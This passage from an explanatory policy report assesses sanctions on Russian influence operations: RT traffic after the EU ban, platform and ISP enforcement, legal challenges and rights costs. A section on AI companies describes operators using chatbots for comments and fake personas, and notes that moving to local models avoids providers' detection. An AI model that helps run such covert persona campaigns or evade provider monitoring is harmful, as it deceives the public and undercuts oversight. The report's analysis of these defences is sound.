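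Platforms don't publish what they pay out, so these audits show that listed people could earn money, not that they did. Victoire Rio of What To Fix told Euronews (2026) that platforms should assess their payment schemes as a risk under the DSA, and that transparency was the group's first demand. Such payments would matter little to the SDA, which relies on Kremlin contracts, but an independent influencer may depend on them. A platform also has to know where to send the money, so it cannot easily claim that it didn't know the customer.

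### What the 2022 ban did to RT and Sputnik

The best figures on audience loss come from the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik, although this was a broadcasting ban, not an asset freeze.

In *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union* (2022), Balint, Wildon and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, compared traffic to 69 news sites before and after the ban. The sites belonged to RT or to Rossiya Segodnya, the state media group that runs Sputnik.

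| Traffic measured | Before (July to September 2021) | After (2022) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits from the EU | 54 million a month | 14 million in June | −74% |
| Visits worldwide | 977 million in three months | 797 million, April to June | −18% |
| Visits from search engines, worldwide | Not given | Not given | −100% |
| Visits from social media, worldwide | Not given | Not given | −70% |

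Visits fell about four times as steeply in the EU as worldwide, which one would expect if the ban worked. The change in traffic also differed by platform. By June 2022, links from Facebook brought no measurable traffic, while traffic from YouTube and Twitter had fallen by 64% and from Instagram by only 28%. The number of visitors from WhatsApp roughly tripled, and the number from Telegram rose from zero to 24,000.

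Some of these figures may overstate the ban's effect. The traffic service gave only the top five countries for each site, so visits from a country could appear to fall to zero when it had only dropped out of the top five. People in the EU who used a VPN to get round the ban would have been counted as visitors from somewhere else. The 100% fall in search traffic is also hard to take literally, because some of the 69 sites publish in Russian and Russian search engines had no reason to hide them. Missing data may explain part of the fall. The invasion, which began days before the ban, could also have put European readers off Russian state media.

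*Blocking the information war* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) studied the people most likely to want RT. It followed 492 public Facebook groups in Western Europe that regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy material, for three months before and three months after the ban. Sharing of RT and Sputnik links fell sharply. The groups did not switch to other pro-Russian outlets that remained legal, but they did post more links to alternative platforms, especially Telegram, and the share of pro-Russian content among those posts doubled. A determined reader could still find the material, but had to leave Facebook to do so.

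Three years later, ISD's *Holding the line* (2025) tested whether internet providers were still enforcing the ban. Analysts tried to look up 58 web addresses of banned outlets through the three largest providers in each of six countries. The providers blocked 247 of the 1,044 attempts, or 24%.

Each German provider blocked between 25 and 33 of the addresses. One Italian provider blocked more than two-thirds, and the other two blocked none. No Slovak provider blocked any, because Slovakia's legal power to block them had expired in 2022. Nine of the 18 providers blocked rt.com, but only one blocked Sputnik's main English address, perhaps because the EU publishes no complete list of addresses.

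The test covered internet providers, while much of the fall in 2022 seems to have come from search engines and social networks, so it doesn't mean that the ban lost three-quarters of its effect. It also counted an address that nobody visits as much as rt.com. Even so, five of the banned sites each had more than 50,000 monthly visitors from Germany, where blocking was the most consistent. A provider's block doesn't affect users whose devices look up addresses through another company's directory, such as Cloudflare's or a Russian one.

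Banned outlets were easy to find on X as well. In May 2025, ISD counted about 49,100 posts there that linked to banned sites, from roughly 2,450 accounts. The count includes posts in every language, and many of their readers probably lived outside the EU, where the ban doesn't apply.

### What AI companies can refuse

A company that sells access to an AI model is in much the same position as a platform that sells adverts. The AI company's case is even clearer under the American rules, because the exemption for informational materials excludes services that help create those materials. On that wording, an American company that drafts an article for a listed contractor provides a prohibited service, even if the article could lawfully circulate.

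The SDA was an early user of ChatGPT. Minutes from June 2023, a month before the SDA was first sanctioned, mention ChatGPT as a tool for making memes and cartoons in the style of Monet and Gauguin. In May 2024, two months after the United States sanctioned the SDA, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to five covert influence operations. One was Doppelganger, whose operators had used OpenAI's models to write comments in several languages and translate articles. The US sanctions were probably not the main reason for the bans, because OpenAI presented the bans as enforcement of its own policies and also banned operators who were not under sanctions.

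Other AI companies have taken similar action. Google reported in January 2025 that groups running influence operations had used its Gemini models for research, translation and drafting, and that Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of this use. In April 2025, Anthropic said it had banned a commercial service that used its Claude model to run more than 100 false personas on Facebook and X. The service used Claude to write comments and to choose when each persona should like, share or reply to a post. Anthropic did not tie the service to a particular government, so there was no customer on a sanctions list to look for.

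These bans close an operator's account, but the operator can open another with a new email address or switch to a rival's model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia, so an SDA employee had to hide his location even before any sanctions listing applied. An operator that runs a downloaded open-weight model, as the CGE does, doesn't need an account.

The bans may be more valuable for what AI companies learn than for the accounts they close. An AI company can see a customer's prompts and drafts before anyone publishes the text. If one customer asks for 50 comments by fictitious Germans, the company can pass the comments to Meta or X, which can search for the accounts that posted them. An operator who moves to a local model also avoids this detection, which may be a better reason to move than the fear of losing an account.

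AI companies can also spread a sanctioned outlet's work even if the outlet isn't their customer. In 2025, ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, and about 18% of the answers cited Russian state-linked sources. The share rose from about a tenth for neutral questions to about a quarter for questions worded to invite a pro-Russian answer. Espreso reported on traffic data showing that chatbots sent visitors to eight Russian propaganda sites under European sanctions during the last three months of 2025.

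Espreso does not regard this as a direct breach of sanctions by the AI companies. But in 2022 the Commission reasoned that a search engine "facilitates" a banned broadcast if it shows European users a link to RT or a short description of its content. A chatbot that searches the web and cites RT does nearly the same thing. If the courts accepted the comparison, AI companies would have to filter their sources for European users. Filtering out rt.com would be fairly easy, but filtering out the Pravda network's translations would be harder.

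### African Stream and RT

African Stream was an online outlet in Nairobi that made short political videos for audiences in Africa and the diaspora. On 13 September 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that RT secretly ran it, which the outlet denied. YouTube, Meta and TikTok removed its accounts soon afterwards, although the United States had not sanctioned African Stream itself. It closed in the summer of 2025.

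This looks more successful than most of the listings. The outlet had built its audience on the platforms, so it lost its distribution and most of its followers when it lost its accounts. Other causes may have contributed, since a secret backer has less reason to keep paying for an outlet after it has been exposed. The platforms also did not act independently of the government, since they moved only after Blinken had publicly named their user. Platforms need that public identification more than any other part of a listing, and a speech was enough to provide it.

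The SDA's adverts come closest to a case of sanctions without effective action by a platform. They continued for about a year after the EU sanctioned the agency.

RT has faced both sanctions and takedowns. The United States sanctioned its parent companies on the day of Blinken's speech, and within days Meta banned RT from its services worldwide. TikTok removed about 40 accounts linked to RT and Sputnik, according to RBC-Ukraine. Both companies had allowed RT outside Europe for more than two years after the EU ban, so the American action very probably prompted the change. Meta cited its own rule against foreign interference, which allowed it to go further than the sanctions required and remove RT for users in countries whose governments had imposed no ban, such as Brazil and Kenya.

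No one has measured how much of its worldwide audience RT lost as a result. Colley notes that most research examines one countermeasure at a time. Studying several together is hard, as in the RT case, where the listing, the speech and the takedowns all came within about ten days.

### One outlet over a year

A hypothetical example shows why platforms' response to an outlet's return matters so much. Suppose an outlet has 100,000 visits a week, or 5.2 million a year. A sanctions listing leads its host to cut it off, and it is offline for two weeks. It returns under a new name with 30% of its old audience and regains ten percentage points a week.

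The site loses 200,000 visits during its two weeks offline. In its first week back it gets 70,000 fewer visits than usual, and this shortfall shrinks by 10,000 each week until the site fully recovers, which adds another 280,000 lost visits. Altogether it loses 480,000 visits, or 9% of the year's total.

| What happens | Visits lost | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| It restarts at once, then recovers as above | 280,000 | 5% |
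| It is offline for two weeks, then recovers | 480,000 | 9% |
| The same thing happens every 13 weeks | 1,920,000 | 37% |
| It is offline for two weeks, and platforms then hold it at half its old audience | 2,730,000 | about 53% |

Returning immediately, with the help of AI or a spare server, would save the outlet only four percentage points. The outlet loses far more when platforms recognise its successor and keep it out of search results and recommendations, because this removes 50,000 visits in every remaining week. Four cutoffs a year do less damage, and each requires somebody to find the outlet again.

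Holding an outlet at half its audience is not an extreme assumption, since RT and its sister sites had only 26% of their earlier EU traffic three months after the ban. But RT was well known, whereas platforms would have to recognise an anonymous successor for 50 weeks, through any further changes of name. The example also assumes regular readers, which Storm-1516's throwaway newspapers don't have.

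A listing deserves credit for the difference between 9% and 53% only if the platforms acted because of it.

### Who passes on the leads

Governments and platforms each hold part of the information needed to recognise a successor. An intelligence service may know who pays a contractor, while a platform can see which accounts share devices, phone numbers and payment cards. In 2020 the FBI told Facebook about Peace Data, a fake left-wing news site run by people connected to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Facebook used the tip to find and remove the site's accounts while the operation was still small.

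The United States dismantled much of this system in 2025. In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed such tips to companies, and the federal cybersecurity agency halted its work on election disinformation. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, which had worked with allied governments. In August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the centre that brought together intelligence on foreign influence. Officials justified the closures partly by accusing these offices of encouraging censorship.

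The Treasury can still list a contractor, but these changes removed people who gathered the evidence for listings and who could tell a platform which accounts a listed contractor was using. The size of the loss is unknown, because neither the government nor the companies publish how many tips pass between them. Meta, Google and OpenAI have their own investigators, who don't depend on the FBI for most of their work.

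Europe has kept its channels for sharing information about influence campaigns. Colley lists the EU's Rapid Alert System (set up in 2018), an information-sharing centre on foreign manipulation (from 2023), and the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism. The EU's diplomatic service also records campaigns in a standard format, so analysts can compare a new operation with those seen in other countries. Some officials complain that attending several such groups takes time away from responding to campaigns.

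Volunteers and researchers also do some of this work. The Counter Disinformation Network, which brings together 58 organisations, issued about 80 alerts in a little over a year. In September 2024, researchers gave X a description of how Doppelganger's accounts behave. Bluesky received the same information and used it to act effectively against the campaign. X had held the description for ten months when researchers found Doppelganger posting there in the summer of 2025, so a lack of leads does not explain why those accounts stayed online.

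## Whom a listing deters, and what it costs in rights

On 15 December 2025 the EU listed John Mark Dougan, who runs fake news sites from Russia, and Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel who comments on the war in Ukraine from his home in Brussels. Dougan had very little money, and he kept it in a Russian bank. Baud lost free access to his accounts and pension, and could no longer travel home to Switzerland. The threat of a listing deters people from taking part in a campaign only if they have something to lose, and most such people live, bank or travel in the countries that impose the sanctions.

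### Staff and commentators in Russia

No SDA employee is known to have left because of a listing. The six commentators whom the EU listed alongside the agency's staff in November 2026 mostly seem just as hard to deter. According to Martin, two are television hosts, one is a former separatist official from Donetsk, and another, the military blogger Yurii Podoliaka, has raised more than a billion roubles (about $12 million) for Russian forces. He can collect roubles from Russians without a European bank. Chay Bowes, the Irish RT correspondent, may have more to lose, because the freeze covers anything he still owns in Ireland.

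The EU had listed ten other people and one organisation on 15 June, including an influencer and a bishop (Euronews, *An influencer, a PR specialist and a bishop*, 2026). It is too early to say what the people listed in June and November lose as a result, or whether they publish less.

Emigrants are an intermediate case. In May 2025 the EU listed Alina Lipp and Thomas Röper, two German bloggers who live in Russia and, according to WSWS's *Ban on Red Media* (2025), often follow the Kremlin's line. Britain listed the British video blogger Graham Phillips in July 2022, when he was filming in Russian-occupied Ukraine. He could then no longer pay the bills on his home in Britain without a licence. He kept publishing, so a freeze can burden an emigrant heavily without reducing what he produces.

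Even less is known about staff in Iran, such as the listed employees of Emennet Pasargad.

### The letters to American writers

The Strategic Culture Foundation is an online journal in Moscow that the United States listed in April 2021, calling it a front for Russian intelligence. It published articles by Americans. The Treasury could not use its election order to list these writers, but they could be fined for working with the journal. Baldwin (2021) confirmed in *US Government Threatens Writers With Heavy Fines* that two of them had received warning letters from the Treasury.

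One was Daniel Lazare, who describes two visits from the FBI in an interview published by the Ron Paul Institute as *US Blacklists Strategic Culture Foundation in Attack on Independent Journalism*. The first came before the listing, in the summer of 2020. Lazare declined to answer questions, and the agents left politely after about five minutes. In November 2021 one of them returned with a threat the listing had made possible, a Treasury letter that cited the election order and warned of penalties.

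The Garrison Center's *Censorship as an Investment* names the other writer as Michael Averko and quotes the maximum fine, $311,562 or twice the value of the transaction. For an article that earned $100, the fine could be more than 3,000 times the fee. A fine that large gives anyone with savings in America a strong reason to stop, but the letters prove only that the government threatened it. If a writer did stop, two visits from the FBI might have worried him as much as the fine.

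A case from the same month suggests that the FBI can have this effect without sanctions. *Russian diaspora group in US disbands blaming FBI foreign agent probe* (The Moscow Times, 2021) reports that the Russian Community Council of the U.S.A., which organised cultural events, suspended its work and blamed an investigation under the law on foreign agents. The council said 300 members had come under pressure and that it had never received any money. If this is true, the investigation ended lawful activity that no campaign had paid for.

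### How red. closed, and what happened to its founder

The news platform red. covered pro-Palestinian protests and was popular on the anti-colonial left. Its founder, the Berlin journalist Hüseyin Doğru, had worked for Redfish, a video project financed by RT's agency Ruptly. The EU listed Doğru and his Turkish company, AFA Medya, on 20 May 2025. It accused them of spreading disinformation and of coordinating with activists who had occupied a Berlin university, which red. denied.

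Red. announced its closure before the EU made the listing public. It blamed a press campaign and state pressure, which it said endangered its staff. An EU document naming some of the others listed that day had leaked by 8 May, so red. may have known it would be listed. But the closure came too early for the freeze to have forced it by cutting off red.'s money.

The effect on Doğru himself is much clearer. *German journalists union applauds financial repression against Hüseyin Doğru* (2026), a sympathetic account, reports that he could use only €506 a month in basic welfare support. When the newspaper Junge Welt tried to employ him, Germany's central bank classed the job as prohibited economic assistance. Bianet's *EU strips journalist Hüseyin Doğru of livelihood over pro-Palestine reporting* reports that a court refused to make his bank release money for a telephone bill, reasoning that hardship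 is part of a sanction.

In March 2026 German customs also froze the accounts of Doğru's wife, and he said the family could no longer pay rent or buy food. Customs suspected her of helping him get round the sanctions, partly because she had taken out car insurance after his policy ended. It later provisionally suspended the freeze, but a bank then blocked his mother's savings. Much of this comes from Doğru, though he has published extracts from the official letters.

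### Attention without income

A listing can also make someone better known. The law professor Bernhard Wegener argues in Verfassungsblog's *The EU Sanctions against Jacques Baud* (2026) that such listings increase the reach of the propaganda they are meant to fight. Swissinfo's *EU extends sanctions against Jacques Baud* reports that Baud's YouTube videos have had several million views. Wegener may be right, but that total does not separate views from before and after the listing, and Baud already had a following.

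Inside the EU it is hard to turn this attention into money. A publisher who signs a contract with Baud risks prosecution, and so do people who donate to Doğru, as Jungle World notes. The freeze may therefore take away a commentator's income while the audience grows. This makes it a poor way to silence someone who would speak for free, though it works better against someone who does it for a living.

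A supporter outside the EU can replace part of what a listed person loses. Nathalie Yamb, a Swiss-Cameroonian activist and critic of French policy in Africa, has been on the EU list since June 2025. Moutila (2026), in *Suisse*, reports that she calls the consequences a "civil death". But she is also a special adviser to the president of Niger, a post the EU can't take away, and travels on a diplomatic passport.

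### Firms with Western banks

A private firm should be easier to deter than a patriotic blogger because it works for profit and needs a bank. No firm is known to have turned down influence work for fear of a listing, but a firm that did would have little reason to announce it.

The firm that closed fastest did so after criminal charges. Tenet Media, the Tennessee company that paid commentators with RT's money, shut down within days of the September 2024 indictment of two RT employees, although prosecutors had not charged the company itself. Its business depended on American presenters and on YouTube, and it could keep neither once the source of the money was public. The closest equivalent after a sanctions listing is PQ Hosting's announced withdrawal from Europe, though sanctions may not have caused it.

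Sanctions more visibly affect firms that might deal with somebody already on a list. Junge Welt could not hire Doğru, and his mother's bank acted against her, a pensioner whom no government had listed. A bank has little to gain from keeping such a customer and could face a penalty for missing a connection to a listed person, so it may refuse even lawful business. Such refusals help constrain a campaign if the customer is a front for the SDA, but they also harm relatives and employers who have nothing to do with one.

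### The rights objection

Critics object first to the procedure. In the EU, the member states' governments, acting through the Council, agree on a name in private without hearing from the person. The freeze applies as soon as they publish the name, and no judge has to approve it beforehand. If the person sues, the courts ask whether the Council had a sufficiently solid factual basis, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. British ministers need only reasonable grounds to suspect that the person was involved in the sanctioned activity.

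The second objection is that the conduct may be lawful. The EU calls Baud a regular guest on pro-Russian programmes and a "mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda", and says he accuses Ukraine of arranging its own invasion to join NATO. Wegener accepts that parts of this description are accurate and considers the claim about Ukraine misleading. But that claim is an opinion, and no European law forbids Baud to hold or publish it. Europeans have a particular interest in arguing about how the war began because they are paying for Ukraine's defence.

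Officially, the EU listed Baud for supporting Russian government actions that threaten other countries, not for his opinions. The public documents do not explain how he supports those actions, and they mention no payment or instruction from Moscow. Baud says he has never received money from Russia and has stayed off Russian media since the invasion. When the Council renewed his listing until October 2027, it kept the charge of threatening another country's stability or security, added one of undermining democracy, and removed the reference to Ukraine. It left the specific allegations unchanged and gave no reason for the new wording.

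The legal text makes this possible because it covers anyone who supports or "otherwise facilitates" information manipulation. Wegener asks whether every opinion that departs from EU policy would then qualify. In *Legal Opinion Sanctions against individuals* (2025), the former EU judge Ninon Colneric and the international lawyer Alina Miron conclude that the regime as a whole is incompatible with European human rights law. Two members of the European Parliament commissioned the opinion, but Colneric and Miron's expertise gives it some weight.

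A third objection is that the measures are severe. A convicted criminal in Germany may pay a fine and go back to work, whereas Doğru can't take a job while he remains on the list, and nobody can tell him how long that will be. The exemptions for basic needs also take effect slowly. Baud regained access to his Belgian account from mid-March to the end of June 2026. He requested a new exemption in early May, but the Belgian authorities did not grant it until October, and he still could not use the account in the middle of that month.

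Finally, fear of a listing affects people who have nothing to do with a campaign. Two days after the EU listed Baud, a German government spokesman warned that everyone active in this field "must reckon with it happening to them too". The warning might keep a freelancer from taking the SDA's money, but it could also lead a historian who thinks NATO provoked Russia to turn down an interview, and nobody would count that as a harm of the policy.

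### The governments' reply

Governments answer that a listing is a preventive measure, not a punishment, so it does not need a criminal trial. It is temporary, the Council reviews it every year, and the listed person can challenge it in court. They also argue that advance warning would let targets move their money. EUobserver's *EU can sanction Russians without warning, court says* reports that the EU's General Court accepted this argument in January 2025 when it rejected a complaint by the Russian telecoms company MegaFon.

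They also say that they are acting against foreign state operations, not opinions. The US Treasury justified a set of listings in March 2022 by saying that Russian intelligence services use outlets to spread false stories. The German Foreign Office said that almost all the country's security authorities had worked together to prove that Russia used red. for information manipulation. Germany's largest journalists' association accepted this assessment and declined to criticise the sanctions on Doğru. That gives the government some support, but the association did not investigate for itself.

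The reply is convincing for the SDA's staff. Their own records show quotas, forged documents and a client in the Kremlin, and voters do not benefit from a debate in which one side impersonates Der Spiegel. The reply is much less convincing for Baud, who speaks under his own name. The Council has not publicly explained his supposed link to Moscow. Secret intelligence might establish one, but even then the Council should at least tell the public what kind of link it alleges, as it did when it said that Dougan received Russian support and instructions.

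Surprise also matters less after the first day, since frozen money can't be moved. The Council can therefore hear people before it renews a listing. In August 2026 it wrote to Yamb that it intended to keep her on the list for another year, and it did so two months later. allAfrica's *Cameroun* (2026) reports her saying that the letter cited her post in Niger and her 2019 speech in Sochi. Off Investigation's *Nathalie Yamb dénonce la Françafrique, l'UE la sanctionne* (2026) still finds serious problems with the evidence and with her right to defend herself.

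### What the courts have decided

Judges have mostly sided with governments when the target belonged to Russian state media. In 2017 the General Court upheld the EU listing of Dmitry Kiselev, the head of the news agency Rossiya Segodnya, but said that the category of people who "support" Russian propaganda must stay narrow. It relied on Kiselev's official position, his extreme statements and his place in the Russian power structure. It also noted that the listing hardly restricted his freedom of expression, since he lived and broadcast in Russia.

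This last reason makes it hard for a listing to be both lawful and a strong deterrent. A listing is easier to defend in court when the target lives in Moscow and can keep speaking, but that target also has the least reason to fear it. Baud's listing affects his life far more, so the Council should need better reasons for it.

The General Court also upheld the broadcasting ban on RT France in 2022, because the Russian leadership controlled the channel and used it for continuous propaganda. Giuliano Vosa objects in Verfassungsblog's *Send Not to Know for Whom the Bell Tolls* (2026) that the judges considered the facts only from the EU's standpoint and that the ban applies regardless of a programme's content. In March 2025 the court dismissed a challenge to the bans by three Dutch internet providers, according to a European Audiovisual Observatory summary. Roberto Mastroianni, who drafted that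 ruling and has since left the court, told other judges in a 2026 speech that freedom of information is an ideal case study of how EU powers extend into areas the treaties don't expressly mention.

In Britain, the High Court dismissed Phillips's challenge to his listing in January 2024. It accepted that the listing interfered with his freedom of expression but found the interference proportionate. Phillips had worked alongside Russian forces in occupied territory and had filmed an interview with a British prisoner of war, so the ruling is of limited help to a government that wants to sanction a studio commentator for their opinions.

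The Council does lose cases when its facts are out of date. In September 2025 the General Court annulled two decisions against the businessman Dmitry Pumpyanskiy because they relied on executive posts he no longer held (Fleming-Jones, 2025, *EU court annulled Council’s Pumpyanskiy decision on eve of Russia sanctions rollover*). Yamb could make a similar argument about a seven-year-old speech, and Baud about television appearances from before the invasion.

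Winning in court may not get a person off the sanctions list, however. In November 2026 the EU's top court confirmed that the Council had unlawfully sanctioned the Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc in May 2023. But he was on an updated list by then and stayed on it, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026). A court sentenced Plahotniuc to 19 years for bank fraud and other crimes, so few people will sympathize with him, but a journalist could also spend three and a half years overturning one decision and remain sanctioned under a later one.

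No EU court has yet ruled on whether the Council can list an independent commentator living in the EU for spreading disinformation. Xavier Moreau, a commentator on the same list, lost his case in March 2026 because he had applied too late, so the judges did not decide whether the EU was right to list him (Lester, 2026, *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*). Baud filed his case the same month. In May, a year after his listing, Doğru was still waiting for a hearing, according to Brussels Signal's *Totalitarian sanctions* (2026). A member of the European Parliament made more than 50 phone calls to get him permission to travel to an event in Brussels.

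### American protection for speech

American law protects the exchange of publications more explicitly. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to restrict trade in informational materials, and in 1994 it widened the exemption after the Treasury interpreted it narrowly. Americans can therefore read the Strategic Culture Foundation's articles, link to them and import its books, but the Treasury treats writing a new article for the foundation as a prohibited service.

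In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's measures against TikTok, partly because the measures would have restricted the videos people exchanged on it, which the exemption protects. The exemption is therefore an obstacle to any American version of the EU's ban on RT, but it is less of an obstacle to cutting off an influence contractor's servers or payments.

The First Amendment also limits sanctions, but it protects some people in a campaign more than others. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the Center for Geopolitical Expertise could not invoke the amendment. Americans do have these rights, including a right to receive foreign propaganda, which the court recognised in 1965. But in 2010 the court let the government forbid Americans to give terrorist organisations training and advice, even for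 peaceful purposes, while distinguishing this from independent advocacy, which remains protected.

Under that distinction, Lazare could have praised Russian foreign policy on his own website without risking a fine. Writing the same article for the foundation's editors looks more like a service to a listed party. The 2010 ruling might not cover this, because the case concerned terrorism and a court might be less willing to defer to the government over a magazine article. The letters to Lazare and Averko are not known to have led to a fine, or to a court case that would have settled the question.

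### Retaliation and misuse

Russia often retaliates against journalists. After the EU extended its broadcasting ban to four more outlets in 2024, Russia blocked 81 European outlets. The EU named outlets it considered state-controlled, while Russia blocked many independent newspapers, so the two measures are not equivalent. But Russians lost more sources of information than Europeans did, and that is a drawback of the EU's policy even if Moscow is to blame for it.

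Other governments can use the same tools against their critics. In July 2026 Turkey froze the assets of Doğan Ertuğrul, a journalist who has had asylum in Austria since 2016 and runs a website critical of the Turkish government. Turkey alleged links to terrorism, and the freeze included his private pension savings, according to *Erdoğan rejiminden sürgündeki gazeteci Doğan Ertuğrul’a yeni baskı* (2026), a report from the Turkish opposition outlet Samanyolu Haber. Turkey did not need a European precedent to do this, but Austria will find it harder to object to the method if the EU freezes the pension of a commentator in Brussels without a trial.

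The United States has used asset freezes against judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court. The European Parliament responded by awarding the court its Sakharov Prize for human rights (Euronews, *Le Parlement européen décerne le prix Sakharov à la CPI*, 2026). In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine relied on the First Amendment to stop the government from enforcing the sanctions' ban on services against two American human rights advocates who had worked with the court's prosecutor, because the ban restricted more speech than was necessary.

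On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act, and four people who campaign against online hate or disinformation:

- Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index
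- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German organisation HateAid

These bans were based on immigration law and froze no assets, so they were much milder than Baud's listing. They could still have been severe for Ahmed, a permanent resident living in the United States, but within days a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The European Commission condemned the bans the day after they were imposed, nine days after the EU had listed Baud. Its position is easier to defend where a listing is based on published evidence that a person received money or orders from a foreign state. The State Department did not allege that any of the five had received either.

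The bans could also weaken sanctions on real influence campaigns. Governments and platforms get many of their leads from outside researchers, some of whom need to travel to the United States or work with colleagues there. A researcher who fears losing a visa may avoid publishing research about American platforms, including evidence that they failed to enforce sanctions.
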